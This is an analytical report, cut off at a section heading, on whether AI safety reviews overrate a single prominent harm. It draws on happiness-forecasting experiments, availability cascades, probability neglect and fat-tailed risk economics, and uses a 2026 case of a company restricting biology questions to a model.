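# Focalism in AI impact assessments: whether reviews overrate a single prominent harm

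## The question and the documents it is asked about

Focalism is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one is thinking about and too little to everything else that shapes an outcome. Psychologists have studied it mainly in people's predictions of their own happiness. People could make the same error when they assess what an artificial intelligence (AI) system will do to the world, because many assessments centre on one severe and easily pictured harm, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. Companies and governments rely on these assessments to decide what to release and what to restrict, so a consistent error would do harm whether it overstated or understated the risk.

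In June 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had made generally available, and blocked almost all questions about biology. A classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, caught these questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's tests had indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked the questions because the harm from misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

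The company expected the classifier to catch many harmless questions too, and it did. According to the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions across all topics, but they blocked nearly all biology questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported complaints from users whose sessions stopped mid-task over benign requests. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, but the classifier still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. The public model still has strong biology safeguards under the terms in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, but organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, the same underlying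 model with looser safeguards.

One harm drove this decision, and it is hard to say whether it should have. Anthropic names biology and medicine as the field where AI has the greatest opportunity to do good, so the block restricted the largest hoped-for benefit along with the feared harm. The other option the company describes was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Its August announcement contains no estimate of how likely misuse was or how valuable the blocked answers would have been. A critic could argue that the company gave up a great deal of ordinary usefulness because of one vivid danger, and a defender could reply that even a small chance of an engineered epidemic outweighs two months of annoyance. In this report, the focal harm is the single harm at the centre of a review, forecast or debate. The question is whether people who assess AI systems tend to overrate it relative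 to its real share in everything the system does.

The focusing illusion is one of two terms from psychology that describe the suspected error. Schkade and Kahneman (1998) defined it in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* as the tendency, when judging a whole while attending to one part of it, to give that part too much weight. Someone who imagines living in California thinks of the weather, which matters less to Californians than the outsider supposes. Schkade and Kahneman's original question was close to impact assessment. They wanted to know how well people can predict the effect of a changed climate on the well-being of future generations, and they suspected that people would exaggerate the damage by underrating the ability to adapt.

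Focalism, as the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues used the term, means predicting the effect of one event while neglecting the other events that will also shape the outcome. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) gives the example of football fans who predict their feelings after a big win and forget the work deadline and the car that needs fixing. The two ideas overlap so much that this report uses "focalism" for the general error. Both come from research on how individuals predict feelings, though, and a team writing a technical document about weapons risk is doing something rather different.

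### The documents

The word "review" covers several kinds of document, with different authors and purposes, so a narrow focus can be a fault in one kind but intended in another.

The model card is the oldest of the AI-specific formats. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages that the organisation releasing a model would publish alongside it. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as the groups of people or conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The card is mainly for deciding whether to adopt the model for a particular job, although Mitchell and colleagues also wanted people affected by a model to be able to use the card when seeking a remedy. The format does not include an estimate of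 the model's benefits or any kind of total.

A system card covers both the model and the product built around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, whose rationale is that risk arises where data, model and product meet. At the leading developers, system cards have grown into long safety reports prepared before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers chemical and biological risk, automated AI research, alignment (whether the model itself might act against its developers' intentions), cybersecurity and everyday harmlessness. It also shows how a finding affects a release decision. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one, and it released the public version with the same biological safeguards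 as before. Other developers have different priorities. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) contrasts xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1, which concentrates on refusals and resistance to attack, with Meta's for Llama 4, which emphasises environmental footprint among other topics.

Many system cards are backed by a frontier safety framework, a developer's policy stating which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the core of these policies as "if-then commitments", meaning that the developer takes a defined step if a model reaches a defined capability. Amazon's framework, for instance, names three capabilities: helping to spread chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and automated AI research. The evaluation group METR compared twelve such policies. *Harmonizing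 AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports METR's count that nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require such frameworks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists six companies, including Mistral AI, that had promised one and not published it. Under these frameworks, developers decide whether to keep developing or deploying a model, and with what protections. A dangerous capability triggers that decision, whatever benefits the model might also have.

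An algorithmic or AI impact assessment usually comes from the organisation that wants to use a system and covers one particular use. Canada's federal government has departments fill in a questionnaire before they automate an administrative decision. The answers determine which of four impact levels applies, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review or a human making the final decision. The EU AI Act provides for a related fundamental rights impact assessment by public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems. Such assessments help an agency decide whether to go ahead with a particular use for a particular group of people, and with what protections.

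Risk forecasts quantify harms that have not happened yet. Researchers or panels of experts usually write them, and governments and funders read them to choose priorities. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which participants can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They rated 24 risks for severity and for the probability of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic mitigations.

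None of these formats requires its author to state the total effect of a system, so a hurried reader can mistake an accurate document about one harm, such as a biological risk evaluation, for an assessment of the whole system. This matters because, as Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, everyone from policymakers to end users tends to rely on the results in a model's documentation instead of running separate tests.

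### What a full assessment would add up

A simple model helps to keep the possible mistakes apart. Suppose an AI system changes many things at once: how quickly patients get a correct diagnosis, how often criminals succeed at fraud, how much electricity data centres use. Call each of these a factor. For factor i, let Δxᵢ be the change that the system causes, compared with not having it. Let wᵢ be the weight of the factor, meaning how much one unit of it matters to the people affected, with a minus sign if it is a harm. Then

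ΔW = Σ wᵢΔxᵢ

and ΔW is the net welfare effect, the sum of all the system's harms and benefits to the people it affects, compared with not having it. Where a harm is uncertain, Δxᵢ is the expected change, so a 1% chance of 200 deaths counts as two deaths. The model is crude. It assumes that the factors simply add, which fails for a catastrophe large enough to alter the value of everything else, and it leaves open who sets the weights.

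Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds beyond a stated baseline, such as existing tools or rival models. If an attacker could get the same help from a rival's model, the marginal risk is close to zero, however terrible the attack would be. Anthropic's remark that Fable 5 offered weapon-makers something unavailable elsewhere is a claim about marginal risk. Benefits should also be measured against a baseline. A user whose biology question Fable 5 did not answer still got a reply from the weaker model, so the user lost only the difference in quality between the two answers.

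Reviewers can get ΔW wrong in three separate ways:

- They inflate the weight of the focal harm. This is the focusing illusion proper. Overstating the harm's probability has the same effect on the total, although strictly that is a mistake about Δx.
- They leave other factors out.
- They judge each risk singly, so that the judgments do not fit together. Suppose three teams each estimate the chance that the next major AI accident will begin in their own area, and they answer 60%, 40% and 30%. Each figure might pass on its own. Together they come to 130% for outcomes of which only one can happen.

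The first two can go into one expression. Write f for the focal harm and ŵ_f for the weight that the reviewers give it. If they get everything else on their list right, then

estimate − truth = (ŵ_f − w_f)Δx_f − Σ wᵢΔxᵢ, summed over the omitted factors.

When reviewers give a harm too much weight, the first term is negative and the estimate is too pessimistic. The second term can be positive or negative, depending on what they left out.

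In an invented example, a health-advice model leads to two extra serious misuse incidents, each weighted −20, for a total of −40. Its wrong answers delay treatment, for a total of −30, and its right answers speed treatment, for a total of +50. The true net effect is −20.

| Review | Sum | Result | Compared with the truth (−20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits left out | −40 − 30 | −70 | too gloomy |
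| Other harms left out | −40 + 50 | +10 | too rosy |
| Focal harm only | −40 | −40 | too gloomy |
| Everything counted, focal weight inflated to −30 | −60 − 30 + 50 | −40 | too gloomy |

The last two reviews reach the same figure through different mistakes. One gives the prominent harm the right weight but omits other harms, while the other lists all the harms but gives the prominent one the wrong weight. A reader couldn't tell from the figure which mistake a review had made, and a longer checklist would fix only the omission.

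The verdict on the focal-harm-only review also changes easily. If the damage from wrong answers doubles to −60, the true total falls to −50, and the same review, still at −40, is too optimistic. A review of a single harm is too pessimistic only when the effects it leaves out are good on balance, so a document's narrowness does not prove that it exaggerates.

An omission is not always a mistake. A decision compares options, so a factor that is the same under all of them can be left out. Anthropic had already used the electricity to train Fable 5 when it chose how much biology to block, so omitting that electricity use could not have distorted the choice. The value of the blocked answers does belong in the comparison, because it depends on how much is blocked.

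### Three positions, and little direct evidence

The first position is that reviews exaggerate prominent harms, which would seem smaller if all the effects were considered. The second is that reviews are right to concentrate on the worst harms, because a tail risk (a harm of low probability and very large size) can dominate the expected loss. The third is that narrow reviews mainly miss other harms, so the overall impact would be worse than the reviews suggest.

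Public complaints often conflate the first and third. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to critics of the debate on AI and human extinction, cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. It also cites a *Washington Post* article whose sources accused worried researchers of obsessing "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". Obsession suggests an inflated weight, while exclusion suggests missing factors, and evidence for one of these charges is not evidence for the other.

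Direct studies of focalism in AI assessment are scarce. The closest experimental work is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three preregistered online studies with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, headlines about its present harms, headlines about its benefits, or no headlines. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second study, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, but this effect did not appear in the larger third study.

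This result counts against the idea that one frightening topic pushes others out of people's minds. It is weaker evidence about exaggeration, since nobody knows what the correct rating would be. The participants were also members of the public, who weren't writing a document or deciding whether to approve a release. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a literature review, interprets the result similarly, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

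Claims about reviewers themselves are mostly hypotheses. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) ask how known biases might affect AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers. They suggest that a team facing some obvious harms before a launch may set its safety goals narrowly around those harms and miss others. That would be an error of omission, the kind the third position predicts. Their paper is a literature review, and the experiments it proposes on such judgments have not been run.

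## The case that reviews overrate a single vivid harm

A safety team may spend months before a release testing for one harm and writing about it. Proponents of this view suspect that this attention distorts the team's judgment of the whole system. A safety review deliberately directs attention to one part of the system, which is the condition under which the focusing illusion arises. Colleagues, journalists and regulators then repeat the judgment to one another, and little happens to correct it because most predictions of disaster are never clearly tested. Experiments support the first step of this argument, but all of them come from outside AI. The later steps rest on case histories and inference.

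### Weather and life satisfaction

Schkade and Kahneman recruited 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own lives, while others rated the life of a student with the same values and interests at one of the other universities. Everyone scored satisfaction with life overall and with 11 aspects of it, such as job prospects, social life and winter weather, from −5 (extremely dissatisfied) to +5 (extremely satisfied). They also rated each aspect's importance to well-being from 1 to 5.

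After adjustment for demographic differences, Californians rated their own lives only 0.01 points higher than Midwesterners did. Students who rated somebody else's life expected a larger gap. Midwesterners predicted that a Californian's life satisfaction would be 0.57 points higher than a fellow Midwesterner's, and Californians predicted a difference of 0.64 points.

The students had many of the facts right. Californians were 2.35 points more satisfied with their climate than Midwesterners were with theirs. Midwesterners predicted a gap of 3.12 points, and Californians predicted 2.45. In terms of the sum Σ wᵢΔxᵢ, the students estimated Δx for the climate fairly well but got its weight, w, wrong. A reviewer with excellent test results could make the same mistake, because measuring a danger more precisely doesn't correct its weight in the total.

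Schkade and Kahneman then tested whether climate explained the imagined gap, using a mediation analysis, which checks whether a difference between groups disappears once a suspected cause is included in the model. On its own, the region of the person rated had a strong effect on predicted life satisfaction (F = 26.6, where a larger F means a clearer effect). When they added predicted satisfaction with winter weather, F fell to 0.2, and with cultural opportunities it fell to 0.1. Adding job prospects reduced it only to 9.9, which was still highly significant. The imagined gap is therefore associated with expected satisfaction with climate and culture, but the analysis can't establish which came first. Someone who thinks life in California is better overall may rate its weather and cultural opportunities higher for that reason, and Schkade and Kahneman concede that this halo effect may have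 influenced some ratings.

The effects are also modest. A gap of 0.6 points is about 0.3 of a standard deviation, so the students' individual predictions overlapped heavily. On a five-point scale, students rated the importance of climate at an average of 3.06 for someone in their own region and 3.28 for someone elsewhere. That difference is statistically significant but small. It suggests that asking reviewers to write down their weights may not expose the illusion, since their overall judgment can shift while the stated weights barely change.

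In a smaller survey in the same paper, Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how people with paraplegia (paralysis of the legs) spend their time. Students who had never known a paraplegic thought paraplegics were in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative put these figures at 20% and 53%. The proposed explanation is that strangers picture the wheelchair, while friends have also seen everyday activities such as meals and gossip. The survey did not ask any paraplegics, so it shows that the two groups disagreed but not how wrong the first group was.

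The research began with climate change, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which the American electricity industry finances, paid for it. That industry burns fossil fuels, so it had an obvious interest in hearing that people will exaggerate the damage from global warming. The funding is no reason to reject the survey data, but it is a reason to check carefully what the data can show about climate change. The survey compared students living in two familiar climates. It did not cover floods, failed harvests or deaths from heat, and Schkade and Kahneman's conclusion is only about "hedonic impact", meaning how people feel.

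### Football fans and a diary

Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, studied a related error, in which people forget what else will be going on. If this forgetting causes exaggerated forecasts, reminding people of those other events should make their forecasts less extreme. As the reminder, students completed a "prospective diary". They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten ordinary activities, such as going to class and seeing friends, on a particular future day, and then wrote down what they expected to be doing during each hour of that day.

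The first study used 88 football fans from the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech. One or two months before the teams met in 1995, the fans predicted on a nine-point scale how happy they would be in general after a win and after a loss, for the day of the game and each of the next seven days. About half filled in the diary first. For the three days after the game, the diary group predicted a milder effect on their happiness, and they expected to think about the game less. The diary did not significantly change predictions for the day of the game.

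The second study measured fans' actual feelings, because a milder forecast isn't necessarily more accurate. In the autumn of 1997, 263 fans rated their happiness on Mondays or Tuesdays over five weeks. By then, Saturday's result did not have the effect on happiness that the forecasters expected, and Virginia students were slightly happier after losses than after wins. Some fans also listed what they had been thinking about, and three of the 283 thoughts concerned the game.

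The third study followed the same people from forecast to outcome, but it had only 27 participants. Virginia won. Fans without the diary had predicted that a win would leave them 1.43 points above their usual happiness the next day, but they were 0.14 below it. Fans with the diary had predicted 0.08 above and were 0.54 below. The average error was therefore 1.57 points without the diary and 0.62 with it. The direct test of whether the diary reduced the error was only marginal (p = 0.10), although a test of the exact pattern Wilson and colleagues had predicted was clearly significant.

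The fourth study is the most interesting for AI reviews because it used a disaster. Seventy-three students imagined a space shuttle crashing into the Russian space station Mir and killing everyone on both. Some first completed a diary of pleasant, unpleasant and neutral activities, others completed one of only neutral activities, such as cooking, and a control group had no diary. Both diaries moderated the forecasts about equally, although the neutral one should have had less effect if diaries work by reminding people of pleasures that will offset the grief. Wilson and colleagues concluded that diaries work through distraction, because people who realise they will be busy expect to think about the accident less and so to be less affected by it.

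In the fifth study, 62 students imagined a quick and happy end to a war with Iraq. This diary covered a typical weekday instead of a specific date, which made it harder to guess that the two questionnaires were connected. The diary group predicted an average lift of 1.08 points over four days, compared with 2.16 in the control group. No one in the diary group guessed the hypothesis.

Together, the five studies are good evidence that thinking about other events makes forecasts less extreme, but the evidence that it makes them more accurate comes only from football. Nobody could check the forecasts about the shuttle or the war, because neither event happened. Wilson and colleagues doubted that the diary would correct forecasts about major events such as becoming paralysed. Later trials have tried this kind of exercise, called defocusing, on other judgments.

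### From a personal error to an institutional one

Participants in these experiments took the event as given, whether a team's loss or a crew's death, and judged only how much it would matter. In an AI review, people often disagree most about whether the harm will happen, and a different line of research bears on that question.

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. It works well only when common events are also the memorable ones. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe studies in which college students and members of a civic group estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. The participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. They judged homicide about as deadly as stroke,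 which killed about 11 times as many. The errors closely matched the coverage in two newspapers, which ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease. Slovic and colleagues note that the influence could also run from readers to newspapers, since newspapers print what their readers already care about.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how the tendency to judge a risk by how easily it comes to mind could spread from individuals through a society. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt the belief that others seem to hold. In a reputational cascade, people who privately doubt the belief go along with it to win approval or avoid censure. The two reinforce each other, because each new endorsement makes the danger easier to recall and so makes it seem likelier to the next person. Kuran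 and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade.

Everyone in an informational cascade can be reasoning sensibly. In an invented example, several experts judge in turn whether a system is dangerous, starting from even odds. Each has private evidence that is right two times in three, and each hears the earlier verdicts. If the first two both say "dangerous", the odds of danger become 4 to 1. A third expert whose own evidence points to "safe" should halve those odds to 2 to 1 and still say "dangerous". Because the third expert would say "dangerous" either way, the fourth learns nothing from that verdict and faces the same 4 to 1 odds, as does everyone afterwards. If the system is in fact safe, there is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two experts were both misled, and a panel of ten would then be unanimously wrong on the basis of two pieces of evidence.

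Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a chemical dump. In early 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency confirmed low levels of carcinogens in basements near the site but did not consider them threatening. Frightening newspaper stories followed, a resident named Lois Gibbs organised protests, and the state's health commissioner declared an emergency. People who questioned the alarming data faced accusations of joining a cover-up. In 1980 someone leaked a study reporting chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and *The New York Times* put it on the front page before the agency's reviewers had checked it. Officials agreed to relocate more than 900 families. Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites across the country, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work. Yet a panel of experts had endorsed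 none of the reports of serious health effects, and the follow-up studies that Kuran and Sunstein cite found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

One case chosen to illustrate a theory can't show how often cascades exaggerate. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge this in a footnote, pleading guilty to exploiting the reader's own availability heuristic. They also say that campaigns of this kind often do good by forcing attention onto long-ignored problems. Sunstein later made the same point about preparing for disasters in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, writing that people are far more likely to protect themselves when someone reminds them of cases that went wrong.

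Cascades can also occur within a small group, such as an AI developer or a community of safety researchers. Several companies' safety frameworks name the same few dangers, which could result from a cascade or from independent teams looking at good evidence. Telling which would require finding out what each company knew before it read the others' policies. Concern for reputation could also raise or lower estimates of harm. A researcher who calls a biological risk overblown may look careless to colleagues, while an employee who wants to delay a profitable launch may look like an obstacle. The theory of cascades explains how a mistaken estimate could persist, but it gives little basis for predicting whether the estimate will be too high or too low.

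Probability neglect does have a direction, at least when a risk is small and frightening. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, uses the term for people's tendency, when their emotions are strong, to attend to how bad an outcome would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. This differs from availability, which makes an event seem more probable. Here the probability stops mattering much. His clearest evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of a bad outcome:

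| Outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A short, painful but not dangerous electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If $10 is a fair price for avoiding a near-certain shock, a proportional price for avoiding a 1% chance of one would be about 10 cents. The median answer was roughly 70 times that. For the $20 loss, the payment was five or six times the proportional price.

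Sunstein's own experiment was less decisive. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times larger, the average offer rose by 173% if the question described the cancer plainly, and by only 81% if it described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful. He expected this pattern, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

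Anthropic's block on biology questions seems to be a parallel case in AI, since the company explained it by how catastrophic misuse could be and published no estimate of how likely misuse was. That doesn't prove the company neglected probability, because it may have had an estimate and kept it private. Institutions also have more reason than individuals to pay attention to small probabilities. As Sunstein points out, one person can sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but the same risk deserves a good deal of attention when 200 million people face it (400 expected cases).

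Sunstein (2005) argues in *Precautions against What?* that every option carries risks, so nobody can be cautious about all of them, and "precaution" in practice often means caution about whichever risk stands out. A blocked toxicology question could come from someone planning an attack or from a doctor with a poisoned patient, and the attack is much easier to picture.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), who study the same judgments, dispute this line of argument in *Fear of Democracy*, a critique of Sunstein. They hold that regulating risk also means endorsing one contested cultural vision over another. On that view, some of what looks like inflated weight is a value the expert doesn't share. Someone may think deaths from a deliberate attack are worse than the same number from disease, and death statistics can't show that to be a mistake. The objection has much less force against errors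 of fact, such as believing that homicide kills as many people as stroke.

### Objections from research on happiness

The best-known challenge to the forecasting experiments is that participants may misunderstand the questions. A fan who is asked "How happy will you be in general on Monday if your team loses?" may instead predict how the defeat will feel when it comes to mind. That prediction could be accurate and still look wrong when the researcher compares it with the fan's general happiness on Monday. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) proposed that this misunderstanding accounts for part of the error. On their account, people can accurately predict how intensely they will feel about an event, but the procedure makes them appear to exaggerate.

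Wilson and colleagues had anticipated the objection in 2000. In one study, voters forecast how happy they would be after the 1996 presidential election. The researchers reminded them of the election when measuring their happiness afterwards, and their reaction was still weaker than they had predicted. In another study, just 15 students forecast how often they would be in good and bad moods after a football win, a question that is harder to misread. They overestimated the good moods and underestimated the bad ones. After Levine and colleagues published their analysis, Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis had left out many contrary studies, classified studies badly, merged conditions meant to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results.

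The disagreement is mostly about how strong a feeling is at first. Wilson and Gilbert reply that Levine's group accepted that people may overestimate how long their feelings last. *Using emotion to guide decisions* reports a later study of real decisions, such as choosing a medical residency or a college, in which people forecast intensity more accurately than frequency or duration. The focalism experiments were about how long an event goes on mattering, so that part of the case still holds. But the evidence doesn't support a general rule that people exaggerate, because *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* points out that some studies find accurate forecasts and others find forecasts that are too low.

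One of the accurate forecasts concerned the attacks of September 11, 2001. Doré and colleagues (2016) used a ten-year study of Americans' memories and feelings about the attacks, and found that participants predicted the intensity of their later feelings very accurately, up to seven years ahead. The participants made these predictions after the attacks, when they already knew the feelings at first hand, but the results still count against assuming that forecasts about terrible events must be too high.

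A similar problem to the wording one arises when a hurried reader mistakes an accurate document about one harm for a judgment of the whole system. Clearer wording would correct that mistake but not a real focusing illusion.

A second objection is that the outsiders in these studies are partly right. The paraplegia example works because people adapt to disability, but adaptation is often partial, and physical disabilities can cause long-term declines in well-being, according to Coleman (2022), a review of the forecasting research for the Happier Lives Institute, a charity that studies how to improve well-being. The review also reports that kidney transplant patients expected their quality of life to be about 25 points higher a year after the operation, on a scale of 0 to 100, and afterwards rated the improvement at 15. They overestimated the benefit by 10 points, but assuming no benefit would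 have been a larger error, of 15 points, so evidence that people overrate an effect does not show that the effect is negligible.

Coleman also argues that the errors are uneven, and that people probably underestimate how bad mental illness and chronic pain are. Both are hard to imagine from outside, and both continually draw the sufferer's attention, so distraction helps less than it does with other misfortunes. In one study, charity donors guessed that homeless people would rate their psychological needs at 6.81 out of 10 and their physical needs at 8.84. Homeless people rated both at about 8.5. This fits the idea that vivid harms get too much weight relative to less vivid ones, but it also suggests that a reviewer who corrected the mistake would have to raise the estimates of some other harms, which might make the total look worse.

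Schkade and Kahneman close by warning that nothing a person focuses on will make as much difference as the person thinks, but a footnote to their discussion adds that the problem is less severe when the thing really is important. To see why, suppose one harm makes up a share s of all a system's effects, counting both harms and benefits by size. The most extreme focusing illusion would treat that harm as the whole, overstating it by a factor of 1/s. This would be a factor of 20 for a harm with a 5% share, but only 1.25 for a harm with an 80% share. The evidence for the illusion therefore can't settle whether biological risk, for example, gets too much weight, because the size of the possible error depends on the share that reviewers are trying to estimate.

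### What carries over to AI

The mechanism of attention probably carries over to AI reviews, since Schkade and Kahneman did not limit it to happiness. They thought it difficult or impossible to give proper weight to what is in focus and what is in the background at the same time, and they cite experiments on fault trees (diagrams of the ways a machine can fail) as another instance. Much like a Midwesterner imagining California, someone reviewing an AI system is an outsider judging how one conspicuous feature will affect people whose lives contain many other things. The illusion is most likely where a system makes a small, lasting difference to the lives of many people, for instance when someone asks how much a chatbot's flattery lowers its users' well-being.

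The focalism finding applies much less well to mass death. Football fans overestimate how miserable a defeat will make them because they forget that work and friends will distract them. Distraction and adaptation may also help survivors of an epidemic recover faster than anyone expects, but most of the harm is the deaths themselves, which neither can reduce. A reviewer of a biological risk can still leave out the lives that the same model saves, but that is an ordinary failure to count a benefit, and the happiness experiments don't measure how large it is.

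The experiments also differ from AI impact assessments in their participants and task. The students answered alone, within an hour or so, and had no special training in the subject, whereas a safety team has months, test results and colleagues who disagree. Those conditions might correct the error or entrench it, and we can't tell which from these experiments. The students' forecasts could also be checked against happiness measured later, but no one can observe what would have happened if a company had released its model without safeguards.

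How much exaggeration matters depends on what a review is for. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* (Christophe and Hansenne, 2021) distinguishes absolute accuracy, measured by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, from relative accuracy, measured by correlating the two. A team that forecast every harm at twice its actual size would score badly on absolute accuracy and perfectly on relative accuracy. Its forecasts would still be good enough for deciding which harm to work on first, but they could mislead a company deciding whether the benefits of releasing a model outweigh the harms.

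The illusion also applies to good things. California's weather was an attraction, and most of the football forecasts that researchers could check concerned the pleasure of winning. A company that launches a model with a story about curing a disease focuses attention as narrowly as a review of weapons risk does. If the experiments apply to AI at all, we should expect the launch team to overrate the cure and the safety team to overrate the attack. Which error dominates would depend on whose document the decision-makers had read.

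## The case for concentrating on the worst harms

A reviewer can reasonably give one harm most of the attention if it makes up most of a system's expected damage. Defenders of narrow reviews think AI may well be like this. They compare its possible losses to deaths from earthquakes or epidemics, which are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events account for a large part of the total.

Suppose an AI system does two kinds of harm. One is certain and costs 1,000 life-years every year, a life-year being one year of one person's life. The other is a catastrophe that would cost 10 million life-years. How much of the expected loss comes from the catastrophe depends on how likely it is:

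| Annual chance of the catastrophe | Expected loss from it (life-years a year) | Share of total expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 9% |

Two people who agree about how terrible a catastrophe would be can still disagree about whether it deserves most of a review, because they disagree about how likely it is. Experience will not settle that question quickly. Even if the chance is 1 in 1,000 each year, there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without the catastrophe, and by then many people will have concluded that the reviewers worried about nothing.

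A reviewer who thinks the top and bottom rows are equally likely should average their probabilities rather than their shares. This gives an expected loss of 5,050 life-years and a share of 83%. The higher probability largely determines the result because it implies a much larger expected loss.

### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning furthest, in work on climate change. A distribution has a thin tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls very fast as they get worse, and a fat tail if it falls slowly. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), he fitted one curve of each kind to the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both curves gave a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For 10°C or more, the fat-tailed curve gave a probability of 1.4% and the thin-tailed one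 less than one in a million. Two analysts could therefore agree on the likely outcomes but differ by a factor of 20,000 on the probability of a disastrous one.

Weitzman compares how fast probability falls with how fast damage rises as warming increases. On his fat-tailed curve, each doubling of warming cuts its probability by a factor of about eight. If each doubling also multiplies the damage by more than eight, most of the expected loss comes from the extremes.

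In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) gave a general reason to expect fat tails. Past data show the middle of a distribution but contain few or no extreme events. An analyst who is unsure which distribution is right has to average over the candidates, and far enough out, the fattest tail dominates the average. Weitzman proved that under certain assumptions society should pay an unlimited amount to avoid the worst outcomes, a result he called the dismal theorem. He did not take the unlimited amount literally, but concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend mainly on where the analyst chooses to cut off the tail.

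William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that such reasoning can justify almost anything. In his draft paper *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that might destroy all consumption on Earth but could be deflected for $10 trillion. With the utility function Weitzman used, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰.

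Nordhaus showed that the infinite result needs more than a fat tail. Let α measure how strongly people dislike risk. Let the probability density of very low consumption, c, be proportional to cᵏ, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. For α above 1, expected utility is finite if

k + 2 − α > 0.

With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, the left side is 1, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works. With α = 3.5 and k = 1, it is −0.5, and the expected loss is infinite. Nordhaus checked two databases of historical collapses in consumption and found that their tails did not seem fat enough to make the expected loss infinite. Weitzman answered that capping the loss makes the expected loss finite, but it is still very large and its size depends on the cap.

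Neither economist estimated the tail for AI. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen threats that might compare with climate change, but he gave no probability for them and said he intuitively ranked climate change higher. He also didn't think every frightening scenario qualified. He thought genetically modified crops were much less dangerous, because natural selection has already tried countless genetic combinations and kept only the fittest. A defender of narrow AI reviews would need an argument of that kind about AI, since one can't be derived from the mathematics alone.

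Nordhaus suggests checking whether a decision changes as it accounts for rarer disasters, and he uses building codes as an example. Planners deciding how far from a fault to allow houses can work out the distance for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the distance soon stops changing, they can ignore anything rarer. An AI developer could likewise repeat a release decision, assuming each time that the catastrophe is ten times less likely, and see at what point the decision changes.

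### Disasters that allow no second try

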